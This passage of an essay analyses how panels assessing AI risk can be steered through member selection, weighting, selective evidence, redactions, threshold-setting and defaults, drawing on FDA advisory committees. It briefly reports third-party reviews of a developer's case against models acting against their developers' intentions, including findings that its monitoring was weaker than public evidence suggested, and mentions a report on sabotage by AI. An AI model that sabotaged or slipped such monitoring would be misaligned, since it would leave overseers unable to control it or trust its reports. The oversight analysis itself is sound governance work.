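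The payments may not have changed anyone's mind, since companies may hire people who already think well of their drugs. A committee of such people would still lean toward the company even if every member voted sincerely. The wider evidence is less clear. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies, found mixed results on the link between conflicts of interest and members' votes, which was not significant in some of the studies.

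Seats for the public can have the same problem. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, some of whom have ties to organizations that drug companies fund. Kanter and Mankowitz note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026) that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to scientists' ties. An AI company could similarly fund a patients' group that wants faster cures, and a campaign could fund a parents' group that fears extinction. Each could then nominate people from its group to speak for the public.

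Whoever sets the members' weights can change the result, much as whoever chooses the members can. In the example panel, the median falls to 0.5% if the two members with the lowest estimates each count twice, and rises to 10% if the two with the highest do. Laraki and Varloot extend their strategyproof rules to members with unequal weights, but they take the weights as given, so a rule can encourage honesty even when its weights are very unequal.

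Whoever chooses the questions on a test of accuracy can influence the weights based on it, even though this way of setting weights sounds more neutral. In the 2022 tournament, experts beat superforecasters on AI milestones but not overall, so a campaign would want a test about AI milestones and a developer would want a broader one.

### Choosing and framing the evidence

Suppose an AI system has passed five safety tests and failed five. A safe system is twice as likely as a dangerous one to pass each test, and a dangerous system is twice as likely to fail it. The passes and failures cancel out, so a panel member who initially saw a 10% chance that the system is dangerous still does after seeing all ten results. That estimate would fall to 0.35% if the developer showed the panel only the five passes, or rise to 78% if a campaign showed it only the five failures. In both cases every result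 is genuine, and the member reasons correctly unless they have grounds to suspect that someone selected the results.

Drug companies may influence FDA advisory committees more through the people who testify than through the members. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies, found that public speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favorable testimony. Several studies suggested that conflicts among members became less common after a 2007 law, but the review reports no such trend among speakers.

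Accurate figures can also give different impressions. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A campaign could use the same evidence to give the opposite impression, by announcing that AI had doubled the speed of research and leaving out that Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high.

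### Controlling confidential information

A panel can't ask for a test result it doesn't know exists. For its October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR read a version that included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A panel with only the public version would have been more reassured than they were.

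The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Anthropic also redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, though METR was allowed to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but according to Brinsa, a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence that might narrow that range.

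A British parliamentary committee asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 because the details were commercially sensitive, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to withhold the text from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by December 11.

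A campaign can also exploit secrecy by treating every redaction as hidden bad news, or by leaking the most alarming of a hundred test results. Redactions don't always hide something important. METR reported that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

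### Outside evaluators and the companies' own limits

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its systems, and Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially. It also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators.

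These terms are better than the ones that governed the October review. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions. It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Critics doubt that evaluators can be independent on these terms. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. A developer can also choose which evaluators to work with. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its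 latest model to a leading British safety institute.

METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the size and framing of the report's survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

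Landemore and Tang object that the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds. This objection applies even if every evaluator is honest, because an evaluator can establish that a model is below a company's limit without showing that the limit is low enough. Companies can also change their limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, among other changes. A campaign that wrote the limit would have the same power. If it set the limit at 0.05%, the example panel would refuse no matter how its members voted or pooled their honest estimates.

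Medicine has a close parallel, because the definition of a disease determines how many people might need drugs for it. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* describes the panel that created the diagnosis of "pre-hypertension". Three companies that sold drugs for high blood pressure each had ties to eight of the panel's 11 members. Doctors who applied the new definition would have served those companies' interests even if they had no ties themselves.

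### Defaults and advisory verdicts

If a panel can't reach a decision, the default applies. This would happen to the example panel, which splits three to two, if it needed four votes out of five either to permit or to refuse. A developer that may proceed unless the panel objects within 90 days gains by answering questions slowly. If developers need approval first, a campaign against them gains by asking for one more study. Whichever side the default favors can defend the four-vote requirement as a way to get broad agreement, while knowing that it will win if there is none. A developer that can act without anyone's permission has even more power, as the bargaining examples showed.

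Whoever decides whether the verdict is binding also has some control over the outcome. A developer would want only favorable verdicts to be binding, while an opposing campaign would want only unfavorable ones to be. Laraki and Varloot mention that the FDA follows its committees' recommendations 70% of the time. A regulator could reach that rate by following 70% of recommendations to approve and 70% of recommendations to reject. If half the recommendations were to approve, it could also reach 70% by following all of those and only 40% of the recommendations to reject. A government that can overrule the panel on AI should therefore publish how often it does so in each direction, and why.

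### Remedies and their costs

A lottery takes the choice of members away from the organizers, provided they publish the pool of candidates first. But a small panel can be unrepresentative by chance. If 60% of the pool would permit a development, a random panel of five still has a majority for refusal 32% of the time. This falls to 15% with 25 members and about 2% with 101. The draw must also be public, because an organizer who secretly drew three panels of five would have a 68% chance of finding at least one that refuses. A randomly drawn panel can also lack expertise. If one candidate in twenty understands bioweapons, a panel of 25 will have nobody who does 28% of the time. Organizers can reserve seats for specialists, but then they have to choose the specialties, and they still decide who is in the pool.

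Disclosure is easier, but the FDA's is incomplete. According to testimony by the consumer group CSPI (2024), the agency names committee members who receive waivers for direct financial conflicts, but not those it clears despite an apparent conflict. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, calls for more transparency about how the FDA judges conflicts.

Recusal, which removes conflicted members from a decision, has greater drawbacks. Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts* reports that the FDA had persistent trouble recruiting members after it tightened its conflict-of-interest rules. The Searle Civil Justice Institute relays the concern that strict rules can make the agency's decisions worse. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes the usual compromise, in which the FDA grants a waiver if the need for the expert outweighs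 the risk from the conflict. The shortage of unconflicted experts is probably worse in AI, because many of the people who know unreleased models best work for the companies that make them.

The 2014 study suggests that a panel could accept members with ties to several competitors, because such members did not favor the company under review. For AI, this might prevent bias toward one developer, but it would not address an interest that all developers share, such as avoiding a general limit. A panel could let people with these ties explain the evidence and answer questions but not vote.

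Letting each side choose some of the evidence prevents the worst selection. In the example with ten tests, the developer would present the five passes and the campaign the five failures, which would return the member's estimate to 10%. But equal time can create a false balance. If the system had passed nine tests and failed one, the full results would lower the member's estimate to 0.04%, but if each side presented one test, the estimate would stay at 10%. The panel therefore needs a complete list of tests, and the two sides can choose which ones to explain.

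Both sides also need access to the evidence, which takes time to arrange and may require confidentiality agreements. An outside reviewer can at least check what the developer withholds. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of a February 2026 report on sabotage by AI and judged the redactions against four criteria. Byrne's request would go further by letting elected representatives see the evidence.

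Organizers should fix the formula, weights, limit and default before members give their estimates, and preferably before the lottery. Many well-known experts have published their estimates, so anyone who knows who is on the panel can guess which formula will favor their side. Fixing the rules early does make the panel less flexible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a critic's complaint that a new version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Early limits may well turn out to be badly designed, so a panel needs some way to change them. It could apply each change only to later cases, so that nobody can move a limit to rescue a project already under review.

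Publishing results from several panels and formulas shows how much the outcome depends on which panel and formula are used. In the table at the start of this section, five of the nine figures are above a 3% limit and four are below it. Officials who saw only one figure would not know that another panel or formula might have reversed their decision. But officials who saw all nine could quote whichever suited them, so the organizers should name the decisive panel and formula in advance and use the rest as a check. Three separate panels of five need fifteen experts, who may be hard to find, since only nine took part in the ransomware study. In an emergency, one panel could decide on a temporary measure while others repeat the exercise.
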